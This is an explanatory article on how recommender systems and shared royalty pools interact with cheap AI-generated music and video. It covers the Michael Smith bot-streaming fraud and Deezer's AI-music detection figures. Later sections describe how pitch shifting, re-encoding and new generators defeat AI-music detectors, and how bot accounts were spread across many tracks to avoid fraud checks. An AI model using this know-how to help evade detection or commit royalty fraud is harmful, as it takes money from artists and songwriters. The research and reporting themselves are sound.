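# Recommender systems and undetected AI-generated content in music, books and video

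## How recommendation, shared payment and cheap AI production interact

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items each user of a platform sees by predicting what that user will play, read or watch. Music services, video sites, online bookshops and social networks all rely on one, because nobody can browse a hundred million songs. Over the past few years, these systems have also had to rank items made by generative AI models, which are programs that produce text, sound or pictures on request and can make a passable song in seconds. Synthetic content is any song, book, image or video made wholly or mainly by such a model. It is undetected when the platform does not identify it as synthetic, and the platform then ranks it and pays for it like any other item.

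Most platforms pay uploaders according to how much people play their items, often from a shared pot. An item that cost almost nothing to make can therefore turn a profit on very little attention, and its earnings may reduce what other uploaders receive.

### How a recommender chooses

*E2E-GRec* (2025), a paper on training recommender systems, describes the usual pipeline as a series of stages. Candidate generation cuts billions of items down to a small set that might suit the user. Ranking scores that set with a more computationally intensive model, which predicts behaviour such as the chance of a click or the time the user will spend. Re-ranking then adjusts the list for variety, fairness and revenue. Some newer designs, including *UNIQUE* (2026), merge candidate generation and ranking in one model.

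The scores come from past behaviour. In a classic method that De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, explain, the software represents each user u by a list of numbers p_u and each item i by a list q_i of the same length, typically between 20 and 100 numbers. The score is the sum of the products of matching entries:

s(u, i) = p_u · q_i

Training adjusts the numbers until high scores match what users played. Someone who listens to a lot of slow piano music ends up with numbers close to those of slow piano tracks, and the tracks that score highest go to the top of that person's list. Larger systems use neural networks to produce the numbers and add information about the item, the device or the time of day. Tuning a recommender to maximise measured behaviour, such as plays, watch time or clicks, is called engagement optimisation. Spotify says that searching,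 listening, skipping and saving are among the actions that shape a listener's "taste profile". It also lets artists and labels raise a song's chance of being recommended by marking it as a priority, in return for a commission on the resulting streams.

These calculations can all be done without knowing who or what made an item. If listeners respond in the same way to a generated piano track and a recorded one, the two will get much the same score. An exception is source bias, the tendency of some ranking models to place machine-generated items above comparable human-made ones.

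Recommendations shape what people play, and those plays become the data for the recommender's next round of training. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that this feedback loop favours items with early engagement, since early plays bring exposure and exposure brings more plays. They add that this makes click farms and bots that simulate engagement worth paying for.

A new item has no plays to learn from, so platforms set aside some views to test it. *Item Level Exploration Traffic Allocation in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues at Google, 2025) describes a deployed system that divides billions of trial views among millions of new items, which compete only with each other for these views. An item succeeds if the main recommender can later show it some minimum number of times. Equal shares would waste views on items that would succeed anyway and on items that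 never will, so a model predicts how much exposure each one needs. Strong candidates get just enough to succeed, and middling ones get the maximum. Weak ones still get some views, in proportion to how viewers respond, in case the prediction was wrong.

A companion system also limits which viewers are shown a new video. *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes software that withholds a new short video from a user whose predicted satisfaction is more than two standard deviations below the video's average. In live tests, trial views fell by 20% while the stock of videos that the main system could recommend grew by 10%.

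A new upload can expect a few viewers whatever its origin, so an uploader with ten thousand items gets ten thousand small trials. *After One-Click Video* (Zou and Xu, 2026) models these trials by assuming that viewers supply a fixed number T of trial views a day, each returning at most c bits of information about quality. With N new items, each item yields on average at most cT/N bits. Because viewers' time limits T, a hundredfold rise in uploads cuts that maximum to a hundredth. The platform must then either judge items on less evidence or fill more of people's feeds with untested material.

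Even when trials are accurate, most items that pass are mediocre if good items are rare. Suppose 90% of good items pass and 10% of mediocre ones do. If 5% of uploads are good, about 30% of the items that pass are good. If 0.05% are good, the share is below 0.5%. Zou and Xu's simulation has three rounds of trials and starts with 5% good content. Good items make up about 12% of the top tier after uploads grow tenfold, and about 0.1% after they grow a hundredfold.

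These numbers are illustrative, and the simulation gives every item in a round the same trial, which the Google engineers set out to avoid. Their system also cuts traffic to the weakest group when there are too many new items for the available views. That defence depends on reliable early signals, though. If mass producers tune their videos to just pass the trial, the share of good content in Zou and Xu's top tier falls to about 7% after only a threefold rise in uploads. Because trial traffic is set aside for new items, a flood of synthetic uploads takes its first exposure from other newcomers and would hardly affect established acts at that stage.

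### How platforms pay

Music services mostly use a pro rata pool. Spotify allocates roughly two-thirds of its music revenue to royalties, about four-fifths of that for recordings and the rest for songwriting, and divides each country's money by share of plays:

payment = pool × own plays ÷ all plays

A rights holder with 1% of a country's Spotify streams in a month receives 1% of that month's recording royalties there, rather than a fixed price per play. Spotify's *How is streamshare calculated?* (2023), which the company has since updated, puts the value of receiving one in every million streams worldwide at about $10,000 for 2024. Subscriptions and advertising determine the size of the royalty pool, and extra plays do not enlarge it. A track that gathers plays without attracting a new subscriber therefore takes its whole payment from other rights holders' shares, a loss known as royalty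 dilution.

The main alternative to pro rata payment is user-centric payment, which divides each subscriber's fee only among the artists that subscriber played. Suppose an account pays €10 a month, of which €7 goes to royalties, and plays one uploader's tracks 30,000 times. At €0.004 a play, the uploader receives €120 under pro rata payment. Under user-centric payment, the uploader receives at most €7, less than the account cost. *On click-fraud under pro-rata revenue sharing rule* (2026) notes that user-centric payment satisfies a formal condition of "single-user fraud-proofness" and pro rata does not, but still defends pro rata, arguing that its weakness to fraud can be overcome.

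Amazon pays authors enrolled in Kindle+, the subscription it called Kindle Unlimited until October 2026, from a monthly fund. Each author's share of the fund equals their share of all the pages that subscribers read or listened to. Amazon's *Royalties in Kindle+* specifies that only a subscriber's first pass through a page counts, so one account cannot earn an author more by rereading. For October 2026 the fund was $67.7 million, with a further $3.4 million in bonuses, according to the company notices in Releasebot's *Kindle Direct Publishing Updates & Release Notes*.

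Video platforms more often share advertising revenue. On long videos, YouTube gives creators 55% of the net revenue from advertisements on their own videos. A new long video therefore earns its own advertising revenue and hurts other creators only by taking viewing time from them. Payment for Shorts, YouTube's brief vertical videos, is more like payment for music. According to YouTube's *Turn views into income*, the company pools revenue from the advertisements between Shorts and allocates it by share of engaged views in each country, and creators keep 45% of their allocation. From February 2027, YouTube will restrict that revenue to channels with 10 million qualified Shorts views in the previous 90 days, and it plans to offer smaller channels bonuses for things like starting a trend. A bonus is the simplest arrangement for a mass producer because the profit is the bonus minus the cost of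 production, and Zou and Xu observe that nearly the whole bonus is profit when that cost approaches zero.

### When an upload pays for itself

An uploader who cares only about money can reduce the decision to one line. Uploading pays when

expected plays × pay per play > cost of making and delivering the item

Generative AI lowers the cost of production. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026), an economic model of creators' choices, sets the cost of a human-made item at c and of an AI-made one at δc, where δ is between 0 and 1. The AI item's quality, v, can be below or above the human standard of 1, and quality drives engagement. An AI item can therefore be much worse than a human-made one and still be the better investment. If it draws a tenth of the plays at a thousandth of the cost, each dollar spent on it earns a hundred times as much.

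In a hypothetical example, a small music service has a yearly royalty pool of €1 million and 250 million plays a year, so each play earns €0.004. This rate is realistic, since iMusician, a distributor (a company that delivers independent artists' tracks to streaming services for a fee or a share of royalties), gives €0.003 to €0.005 as typical for Spotify. Someone uploads 10,000 generated tracks at 10 cents each, including delivery, and each track gets 200 plays in the year. Together the tracks add 2 million plays and earn €1,000,000 × 2 ÷ 252, or about €7,900, for a cost of €1,000. Everyone else's income falls by 0.8%. If each track had cost €200 in studio time, the uploader would have lost nearly €2 million. A generated track breaks even at about 25 plays, compared with about 50,000 for a studio track.

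Real services have made this harder. Since April 2024 a track on Spotify has needed at least 1,000 streams in the previous 12 months to earn any recording royalty, and Spotify's *Track monetization eligibility* adds a minimum number of separate listeners, which the company keeps secret. Under that rule the 200-play tracks earn nothing. By Spotify's own figures, tracks below the line had been earning about $0.03 a month on average. That is worthless to a musician with one song, since a distributor may charge more than that to release the money, but it comes to $3,600 a year for a catalogue of 10,000 tracks, which suggests why Spotify wanted the rule.

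The threshold is much less effective against a catalogue with a few successes. Suppose that, of the same 2 million plays, 500 tracks get 3,000 each and the other 9,500 tracks share the rest. The 500 alone bring in just under €6,000, about six times the cost of the whole catalogue. The uploader doesn't need to know in advance which tracks will succeed, because each costs ten cents to test and the recommender's trial views identify the successful ones.

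Zou, who has made short videos professionally for more than ten years, says a five-minute science video used to take his team five days. With AI-written animation, the team makes three to five a day with him checking each one, and could make twenty if it cared only about looks. Zou and Xu argue that platforms used to get a first round of selection for free, because the cost of production kept most people out.

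### What causes a play

The weak point in the invented example is the 200 plays, because making a track cheaply does not bring it listeners. Reports about AI music often fail to distinguish between four sources of plays. Bots, which are programs or paid accounts, play tracks to collect royalties or raise their rank. Listeners search for songs they heard about elsewhere. Human editors put tracks on playlists. Algorithms pick tracks for individual listeners, on personalised playlists or in the stream that starts when an album ends. Only plays that come from these algorithms are evidence of amplification by a recommender.

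Platform statistics do not cleanly separate plays driven by recommenders, human choices and bots. Spotify's *Source of streams* divides plays into "active" sources, such as an artist's profile or a listener's own library, and "programmed" ones, where Spotify or another listener made the choice. The programmed group combines editors' playlists, algorithmic playlists and other users' playlists. Spotify reports that more than half of first encounters between listeners and artists in October 2023 came through programmed playlists, with over a quarter coming from the clearly algorithmic Mixes, Radio and Autoplay. Attributing the larger share to the recommender would overstate its role considerably. Bots have no separate category, and one that plays music from an artist's page would presumably be counted as an active listener.

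The causes also overlap. Algorithms order Spotify's search results, so a search for "calm piano" is partly a recommendation, unlike a search for a named singer. Fake plays can trigger real recommendations through the feedback loop. Under Spotify's policy, artificial streams earn nothing and do not help a track's recommendations once the company detects them, but the ones it misses might still affect both. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* reported in 2026 that the French service Deezer classed about 44% of daily uploads as AI-generated but under 3% of streams, and judged most of those streams fraudulent. A count of uploads is therefore very weak evidence of what a recommender promoted.

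### Undetected and unlabelled

An item is unlabelled if its audience is not told that it is synthetic, even if the platform knows. Books are the clearest example of platforms having this information without passing it on. Amazon's *Content Guidelines* require authors to tell the company about AI-generated text, images or translations, even heavily edited ones, but not about AI help with ideas or corrections. The trade blog Writeo, in *Amazon Is Actually Enforcing Its AI Disclosure Rule Now*, reports that shoppers never see this declaration, so a novel can be declared to Amazon and still be unlabelled.

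Labels can also tell audiences less than they suppose. Spotify's *AI Credits* mark generated vocals, lyrics or instruments, but they are optional, and the company warns that a song without them may still involve AI. Its "AI Persona" badge concerns whether the artist is a real person, not how the music was made, according to Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026). A real singer can release generated songs without getting the badge.

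Detectors can miss AI-generated music that has been altered or that comes from a generator they weren't trained on. In *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*, Deezer researchers Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025) trained a detector that distinguished human recordings from machine reconstructions of them with 99.8% accuracy. When they shifted the pitch of the test tracks by up to two semitones, the detection rate for one common family of audio decoder, the component that turns a model's output into sound, fell from about 100% to about 1%. The detector still classified more than 99% of human tracks correctly. Detectors trained on one family of decoder also tended to miss almost all tracks from the others. Afchar and colleagues conclude that such software detects traces of the generators in its training data and classifies everything else as real. Dugelay, Barand and colleagues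 (2026), in *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection*, found similar weaknesses in other detectors and built one that withstands changes of speed.

This default is why a count of detected items is normally a lower bound. A new generator or a simple edit causes AI tracks to be counted as human, and rarely the reverse. Undetected AI tracks also get into the collections of human music that researchers use to test detectors. *IncrementDET* (2026) found and removed 53 probably generated tracks from its collection, identifying them by release dates, formulaic titles and account histories. In an early audit, removing 32 of them raised the share of tracks from the generator Suno that the detector caught from 47.3% to 84.9%, at the same 5% false-alarm rate, because the hidden AI tracks had pushed up the detection threshold. Songs that mix a human singer with generated instruments fit neither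 category, so *How Much AI Is in This Track?* (2026) tries to estimate the proportion of AI-generated sound in a mix.

The lower bound can fail when a detector is run on a catalogue that is almost entirely human-made. Afchar and colleagues' detector wrongly flagged about 0.3% of human tracks as AI-generated. Among new uploads, where synthetic tracks are plentiful, missed synthetic tracks probably outnumber these false positives. But at the same rate, the detector would wrongly flag about 300,000 tracks in an old catalogue of 100 million human recordings.

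## The Michael Smith streaming fraud, 2017 to 2026

From 2017 to 2024, Michael Smith, a musician from Cornelius, North Carolina, used bots to collect streaming royalties on his own catalogue, most of which came from an AI music company. He ran thousands of paid accounts on Amazon Music, Apple Music, Spotify and YouTube Music, and set software to play his tracks on them continuously. US prosecutors describe the case as the first criminal charge over AI-assisted streaming fraud. In October 2026, a federal judge in New York sentenced Smith to 18 months in prison.

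Much of what the public knows about the scheme comes from the indictment, the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024). Its claims are allegations, and Smith pleaded guilty to only one of the three counts. But the prosecutors relied heavily on his own emails, including a business plan.

### The forecast of October 2017

Smith started with songs he already had. His lawyers told the court that in 2017 he used bots to stream his own catalogue, according to Novaknown's *Flagged as Abuse in 2018, Michael Smith's AI-song Bots Kept Getting Paid* (2026), an article based largely on the court filings. On 20 October that year he emailed himself a forecast. He had 52 accounts with cloud computing services and ran 20 streaming accounts on each, which made 1,040. Each could play about 636 songs a day, and he assumed an average royalty of half a cent:

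1,040 accounts × 636 plays = 661,440 plays a day

661,440 plays × $0.005 = $3,307.20 a day, or $1,207,128 a year

At that pace an account starts a new song every 136 seconds, day and night. In a month it plays about 19,000 songs and earns about $95, while an ordinary subscription cost about $10. Smith paid less per account because he bought family plans, which cover several people. Pro rata payment makes the gap between $95 and $10 possible.

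Smith paid people in the United States and abroad to sign up the accounts under invented names. Between about 2020 and 2023, he also put $1.3 million of the royalties, about a sixth of the sum he later forfeited, into the debit cards that paid for the accounts.

His assumption of half a cent a play was probably too high. In February 2024 he boasted in an email that his music had generated over 4 billion streams and $12 million in royalties since 2019, which works out at 0.3 cents a play. At that rate the 2017 operation would have brought in about $724,000 a year.

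### Why he needed so many songs

The forecast amounts to 241 million plays a year. Spread over a hypothetical 50 songs, that would be about 4.8 million plays each, a conspicuous total for a little-known musician. In October 2018 Smith told two others that they needed "a TON of content with small amounts of Streams". In May 2019 he wrote to a co-conspirator, "If we get too many streams on one song it comes down."

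Smith first ran his bots on a music publicist's catalogue, and later offered other musicians fake plays in return for a fee or a share of their royalties, but neither plan gave him enough songs. In 2018 he began working with a music promoter and the chief executive of an AI music company, neither of whom prosecutors named in the indictment. When Smith pleaded guilty in March 2026, the authorities had not disclosed whether either faced charges, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m*.

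The bots began playing AI-generated tracks in October 2018, and the promoter called the first plays a "proof of concept". Under a contract dated February 2019, the company agreed to supply between 1,000 and 10,000 songs a month. Smith would own all the rights and pay $2,000 a month or 15% of the streaming revenue, whichever was greater. At the minimum fee, each song cost him between 20 cents and $2. By June 2019 he reported 88 million plays and earnings of about $110,000 a month, of which the executive and the promoter each received 10%. He asked for another 10,000 songs so that he could "spread this out more".

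The quality of the songs hardly mattered, because bots played them however they sounded. An ordinary uploader's plays depend at least partly on whether people like the music, but Smith chose the number himself and needed only tracks for the bots to stream. In March 2019 the executive told him they were making not music but "instant music". The files arrived named with random strings of letters and numbers, and Smith gave them randomly generated titles and artists to make them look like real releases. The titles included "Zygotic Washstands" and "Zyme Bedewing", and the artists "Calm Baseball" and "Camel Edible".

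By August 2020 the executive was telling Smith that the songs were 10 to 20 times better and could now include vocals. According to prosecutors, the improvement made the platforms less likely to notice the scheme.

The US Department of Justice exaggerated how thinly Smith could spread the plays. Its prosecutors wrote that a billion plays across tens of thousands of songs would leave each song with only a couple, but a billion plays across 50,000 songs is 20,000 each. If the 4 billion plays Smith claimed were spread evenly over, say, 400,000 tracks, each track would have had 10,000 in about five years, or five or six a day. Plays at that rate would be clearly visible, but they would look much like those of a small real audience.

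Spotify's threshold of 1,000 streams a year, in force since April 2024, makes this kind of spreading harder. In the same example, each track gets about 2,000 plays a year. Divided evenly among four services, that leaves 500 on Spotify, too few for any track to earn a recording royalty there. To reach the threshold, a fraudster has to concentrate the plays on fewer tracks, and the totals per track start to look suspicious again.

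### The warnings from 2018 onwards

The first warnings to Smith were about fake plays and came before he used any AI-generated music. On 6 March 2018 a distributor in Manhattan told him that one of his songs showed the usual signs of streaming abuse. He asked the company to release it anyway and wrote, "We have no intentions of committing streaming fraud." In October 2018 the same distributor told him that several services had reported abuse and that it planned to remove all his releases. He called this "absolutely wrong and crazy!" and asked how to appeal.

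Novaknown argues that the October warning taught Smith how to avoid the next one, because he wrote the email about needing "a TON of content" in the same month. This may be right, but the indictment dates the warning only to "in or about" October, so it could have come after the email. Smith made the link with enforcement explicit in December, when he wrote that they needed songs quickly to get around the anti-fraud policies "these guys are all using now".

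In March 2019 one of the streaming services concluded that Smith had faked plays on two albums. It withheld money and informed another distributor he was using, and Smith demanded that it reinstate his music. He denied everything to both companies, telling the distributor, "I have done NOTHING to artificially inflate the streams." Three months later he reported the 88 million plays.

The services therefore acted against particular releases, but the AI catalogue was harder to connect with Smith because it was spread over a huge number of invented artists. He also dealt with at least three distributors over the years, which gave him more than one way into the services. Novaknown found no evidence in the record that the first distributor ever carried out its threat to remove his releases. When another, based in Florida, asked him for an assurance in March 2023, he told it that he would not engage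 in fraudulent streaming.

The Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC) is a nonprofit that collects certain songwriting royalties from US streaming services and pays them to songwriters. According to Music Business Worldwide, it asked how Smith could produce so much music so quickly. In March and April 2023 it halted his payments and confronted him. His representatives replied that he was the "human" author of the songs, and that his listeners came from promoters who also worked with the major labels. On 27 April they told the MLC that they had "clearly demonstrated" that the works were not AI-generated.

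Prosecutors later calculated that Smith's bots played his tracks 80.9 million times on YouTube Music that same month. The MLC's decision to halt payments could not stop this, because the MLC controlled only a small part of his income. Each play earns one royalty for the recording and another for the song, and Smith owned both. At Spotify, about four-fifths of royalties go to recordings. The MLC handles only part of the rest, the royalty for reproducing a song digitally, while other organisations collect the royalty for performing it. If the other services divide their money in a similar way, the halt cost Smith well under a fifth of his royalties. The MLC has since pointed out that it identified the fraud early and protected songwriters' money, which is fair for the share it handles. According to Novaknown, the streaming services kept paying Smith until prosecutors charged him in September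 2024.

### The figures in circulation

Reports of the case give several totals for the money and the accounts. They measure different things:

| Figure | What it measures | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| $1.2 million a year | Expected royalties | Smith's forecast, October 2017 |
| $12 million | Royalties since 2019 | Smith's email, February 2024 |
| More than $10 million | Royalties obtained by fraud | Indictment, September 2024 |
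| $8,091,843.64 | Forfeiture | Plea and sentence, 2026 |
| 1,040 accounts | Accounts running at the start | Smith's forecast, October 2017 |
| Up to 10,000 accounts | Active accounts at certain points | Indictment, September 2024 |

Some outlets kept using the larger sum after Smith was sentenced. For example, Leong (2026) put the royalties at over $10 million in *AI Music Fraudster Forced To Face The Music With 18-Month Sentence*. The forfeited amount is the better estimate of what Smith took, because he accepted it and the court ordered him to pay it. The $12 million figure comes from a boast and may include money that the MLC or the services withheld.

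The two account figures are easier to reconcile because the operation grew. The 80.9 million plays in April 2023 average 2.7 million a day on a single service, four times what Smith forecast for the whole operation in 2017. At 636 plays a day per account, that would take about 4,200 accounts.

Prosecutors compared Smith's streams that month with Taylor Swift's. *Botter Sentenced To Prison In First Criminal Streaming Fraud Case* (Breihan, 2026) reported that his songs had about nine times as many streams on YouTube Music as Swift's entire catalogue. Novaknown specifies that the comparison covers only streams from family plans, which Smith favoured because they were cheap. Swift had 9.3 million streams on those plans. Her listeners also use other kinds of account, so her total must have been higher, and the figures do not establish that Smith had more streams than her overall. They do suggest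 how conspicuous he would have been if anyone had added up the plays on all his invented artists, though a check on individual songs would have missed this.

### The plea and the sentence

Smith initially pleaded not guilty to wire fraud, wire fraud conspiracy and money laundering conspiracy, each of which carried a maximum sentence of 20 years. On 19 March 2026 he pleaded guilty to only the wire fraud conspiracy, which by then carried a maximum of five years, and agreed to the forfeiture. Complex's *Feds Secure First-Ever Streaming Fraud Conviction in $8M AI Music Scheme* gave the expected sentence as 46 to 57 months. On 6 October Judge John G. Koeltl sentenced him to 18 months in prison and two years of supervised release, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026).

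Smith's lawyers had asked for no prison time. In a letter to the court that Novaknown quotes, they called the losses "a drop in an ocean" and said the scheme had not seriously hurt any single musician or songwriter. They added that artificial streaming was common throughout the business, including at major labels and publishers, and that the publicity around the case was enough of a deterrent.

The claim about individual artists is roughly right arithmetically. The forfeited sum averages about $1.2 million a year over seven years. Spotify's figure of $10,000 for one in every million streams implies that it paid out about $10 billion worldwide in 2024. If Smith had taken $1.2 million a year from a pool of that size, everyone else would have lost about 0.012% of their streaming income, or about $6 for a musician earning $50,000 a year. Some people may have lost more in some months, because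 services divide the money country by country and Smith's plays came in surges, but any one artist is unlikely to have noticed.

Shared payment creates a difficulty for the defence because it turns almost any theft of this kind into a very small loss for each victim. The combined loss is still $8 million, and because nobody loses enough to complain, the rights holders depend on platforms and prosecutors to act for them. Judge Koeltl rejected the idea that the fraud had no real victims, telling the court, "The victims are the artists."

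In *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*, Cooke (2026) reports that the prosecution disputed the defence's account of the harm and sought a term closer to four years. Prosecutor Nicholas Chiuchiolo stressed how long the scheme had lasted and how Smith had lied whenever a company questioned him. He told the judge that Smith "knew from the very beginning that what he was doing was wrong". The Music Fights Fraud Alliance, an industry group, argued for prison, saying that potential fraudsters saw little legal risk. Judge Koeltl called the fraud "extremely serious" and also stressed its length. Smith apologised in tears and told the court that he hoped to repay the money by working in audio production after his release.

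A court in Aarhus, Denmark, had already sentenced a man to 18 months in prison in March 2024 for data fraud and copyright infringement, after he used bots to inflate plays of 689 tracks. The Western High Court raised the sentence to 24 months in February 2025 after finding that the fraud was more extensive than the first court had established, according to Music Business Worldwide. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, he had made 37 of the tracks by changing the speed and length of other musicians' songs, and he became the 46th highest-earning composer in Denmark between 2014 and 2017. His methods were much like Smith's, but his catalogue was several hundred times smaller. Bot fraud did not need generative AI, but AI let Smith get thousands of new songs a week without copying anyone's recording, and spread the income over so many names that no single "artist" came near a national ranking.

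### Fake plays and the recommender

Smith's scheme would have worked on a service with no recommender. His bots played the songs he programmed them to play, and he collected royalties from the pool for those plays. Prosecutors did not need to find out whether anyone else heard the music, and the indictment gives no figure for plays that came from playlists or automatic queues.

Two features of the scheme suggest that recommenders sent few real listeners to Smith's songs. First, fake plays can lead a recommender to promote a track when they accumulate on it, and Smith tried to prevent that. A ranking model would have little to distinguish a song with five or six plays a day from millions of other obscure songs. Second, the plays came from accounts that existed to stream his catalogue. A model that matches listeners to items by their past behaviour would mainly link Smith's songs to those accounts,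 so any extra recommendations would go mostly to his own bots.

Some of Smith's tracks may still have reached real listeners. If a service gave every new upload a few trial plays, his hundreds of thousands of tracks could together have received many. This is speculation, and the case is only weak evidence about recommendation. It is much stronger evidence about payment and detection, because for years the services paid for plays that no person had chosen, and the companies that noticed something wrong each acted on the part they could see.

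Identifying the songs as AI-generated would not by itself have proved fraud, because the rules Smith broke prohibited fake plays, however the music was made. But it could have been a clue. The MLC became suspicious because of how fast Smith appeared to be writing songs, and a service that could detect AI-generated tracks in bulk would have had the same reason to check who was playing them. Deezer, which tries to detect such tracks, has concluded that most plays of AI-generated music on its service are fraudulent, so Smith was probably far from the only person to realise that AI-generated songs could be used for streaming fraud.

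## Deezer: counting AI uploads and removing them from recommendations

The French music service Deezer has scanned incoming tracks for AI-generated music since January 2025 and has published its counts every few months. No other service has released such a long series. Deezer keeps the tracks it detects out of its recommendations, so its listening figures provide only limited evidence about recommenders.

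### The counts

Deezer (2025) was receiving about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day when it launched its detector. By June 2026 it was receiving nearly 90,000, according to Deezer (2026). The figures in the table come from the company's announcements. The last two columns show the share of all plays that went to AI tracks and the share of plays of AI tracks that Deezer judged fraudulent.

| Date | AI tracks a day | Share of uploads | Share of all plays | Fraudulent share of AI plays |
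|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10% | – | – |
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | 0.5% (June) | up to 70% (June) |
| September 2025 | 30,000 | 28% | 0.5% | up to 70% |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | 0.5% | up to 70% |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 1–3% | up to 85% (in 2025) |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 1–3% | up to 85% (in 2025) |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | 1–3% | up to 85% (in 2025) |

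Nearly all the growth in uploads came from AI tracks. Dividing the daily number of AI tracks by their share of uploads gives a total of about 100,000 tracks a day in January 2025 and 170,000 in April 2026. In September 2025, when Deezer (2025) reported 30,000 AI tracks a day, the total was about 107,000, a figure that also appears in Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer*. Subtracting the AI tracks leaves between 77,000 and 97,000 other tracks a day at every date, with no clear trend, though these include any AI tracks that the detector missed.

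Deezer's cumulative totals do not fit its daily counts. According to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), Deezer detected 13.4 million AI tracks in 2025 and 42 million between January 2025 and August 2026. That leaves 28.6 million for the first eight months of 2026, or about 118,000 a day, well above the highest daily average Deezer has announced. The company may also be running newer versions of its detector on older tracks, which would raise the total but not the count of new uploads. Deezer did not explain the difference in its announcement.

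### Plays, tracks and fraud

Several outlets have misreported the 85%, which is a share of plays. *Deezer says it has demonetised 85% of all AI-generated music* (Ross, 2026) applied it to tracks. The Star's *Deezer licenses AI music detection tool to French royalty agency Sacem* (2026) reported that Deezer was removing up to 85% of fraudulent AI plays, which would mean it still paid for the rest. SoundGuys repeated this claim and equated the removed plays with the 13.4 million tracks.

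Most AI tracks on Deezer are never played, as Deezer (2025) noted when it introduced its AI label, so figures for plays cannot establish why most of the tracks were uploaded. A few thousand heavily botted tracks could produce 85% of the plays even if hobbyists uploaded most of the songs. Deezer nevertheless concludes that the main purpose of uploading AI tracks is fraud, and The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026) went further with a headline saying that most of the uploaded music "is fraud".

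The 85% figure is also a maximum. Deezer (2026) explained in January 2026 that the share varied by month during 2025, so the average for the year must have been lower. Its October 2026 announcement still gave the 2025 figure.

Across the catalogue, 8% of plays in 2025 were fraudulent. Even if AI tracks had received 3% of plays all year and 85% of those had been fraudulent, they would have accounted for about a third of the fraud (2.55 of the 8 percentage points). At least two-thirds of the fraud that Deezer detected therefore involved music it had not identified as AI-generated. Michael Smith used bots to play his own songs before he bought any generated ones, and many other fraudsters apparently commit streaming fraud without AI.

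The 13.4 million tracks would make up about 11% of a catalogue of 120 million, not 1%. This share of the catalogue is also easy to confuse with the small share of listening.

### What the detector looks for

In most music generators, one model generates the song as a compressed code, and a decoder then turns the code into sound. The decoder expands a short sequence of numbers into 44,100 or 48,000 values for each second of audio, often in stages called deconvolutions. Each deconvolution inserts zeros between the existing values and smooths the result with a short filter.

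*A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025), by Afchar and three colleagues, proves that this method leaves a regular trace. Inserting the zeros copies the spectrum, which is the distribution of the signal's energy over frequencies, at equal intervals higher up the frequency range. Most of the energy sits near zero hertz, so each copy has a sharp peak, and the filter is too short to smooth away all the peaks. If a stage receives f values a second and multiplies that rate by k, the peaks lie at

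0, f, 2f, 3f and so on, up to kf ÷ 2

With f = 6,000 and k = 8, the peaks lie at 0, 6,000, 12,000, 18,000 and 24,000 hertz. Later stages copy these peaks too. Encodec, an open-source decoder, has four stages that multiply the rate by 8, 5, 4 and 2, for a total factor of 320, which gives 161 peaks.

The positions of the peaks depend on the decoder's design, not on the music used to train it. The researchers trained one decoder design four times, using three music collections and two random starting points for one of them, and the peaks appeared in the same places every time. People rarely hear the peaks, but software can find them easily, and their positions can indicate which generator made a track.

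The paper's detector is simple. It averages a track's spectrum over time to blur out the melody, subtracts the smooth background and keeps the band from 5,000 to 16,000 hertz, where the remaining peaks stand out. It then classifies the track using a weighted sum of the values in that band. The detector has about 10,000 adjustable parameters, compared with 20 million in a rival system. It was trained on specific versions of Suno and Udio, two leading commercial generators, and caught every test track from those versions. It wrongly flagged 0.03% of human tracks in that test and 0.13% in another with open-source decoders.

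Afchar and colleagues trained their earlier detector on human recordings and reconstructions of those same recordings, saved at the same bitrate. It reached 99.8% accuracy. Without this matching, a high score could have come from recognising genres, for example if the human music had been mostly classical and the AI music mostly pop. The detector also identified 99.9% of 2,500 short extracts from music that a generator had composed from text prompts.

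### Where detection fails

A detector that looks for known peaks works poorly when the peaks move or disappear. The Fourier paper's detector caught almost all tracks from two older Suno versions that were missing from its training data, but only 40% from an older Udio version. The researchers suspect that Udio changed its decoder between versions.

Altering the audio can have a similar effect, as the earlier pitch-shifting result showed, and so can ordinary file compression. When Afchar and colleagues re-encoded their test tracks in the common AAC format at a low bitrate, detection of one decoder's output fell from 99.7% to 0.8%, while the detector still recognised 99.7% of human tracks. They restored high accuracy by retraining on altered audio, but warn that "there will always be an unseen manipulation or generation method" and compare the work to updating antivirus software.

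Researchers outside Deezer found the same weakness. According to Dugelay and colleagues, *The AI music arms race* (2025) showed that halving the number of audio samples per second changed how detectors, including a commercial one, classified many AI tracks. Dugelay's team solved the problem for speed changes by plotting frequencies on a logarithmic scale. Speeding up a track then moves the whole pattern of peaks sideways without changing its shape, so the software only has to find the pattern's new position. Pitch shifting also weakens the peaks, and the team's figures imply that their detector caught only about one in six pitch-shifted tracks from a recent Suno version at its standard threshold. Their detector also needs retraining for each new generator.

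These failures do not necessarily apply to the tool Deezer runs. In a note accompanying the code for *AI-Music Detection*, Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues (2025) explain that the published method is one component of that tool, that the production version has several more layers, and that its results can differ considerably. Deezer says the production tool can recognise AI music without training data from the particular generator. The published experiments suggest that this is hard, and the company's announcements do not include test results that would show whether the tool can do it.

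### How many human tracks a detector would flag

Deezer says its production tool misses about 2 in every 1,000 AI-generated tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in every 10,000 human ones. The number of musicians wrongly flagged also depends on how many human tracks arrive. The table assumes 90,000 a day, close to what Deezer's counts imply.

| False-positive rate | Where the rate comes from | Human tracks flagged a day | In a year |
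|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Deezer's upper limit for its production tool | 9 | 3,300 |
| 0.03% | Fourier paper, test with Suno and Udio | 27 | 9,900 |
| 0.13% | Fourier paper, test with open-source decoders | 117 | 43,000 |
| 0.3% | Afchar and colleagues' first detector | 270 | 99,000 |

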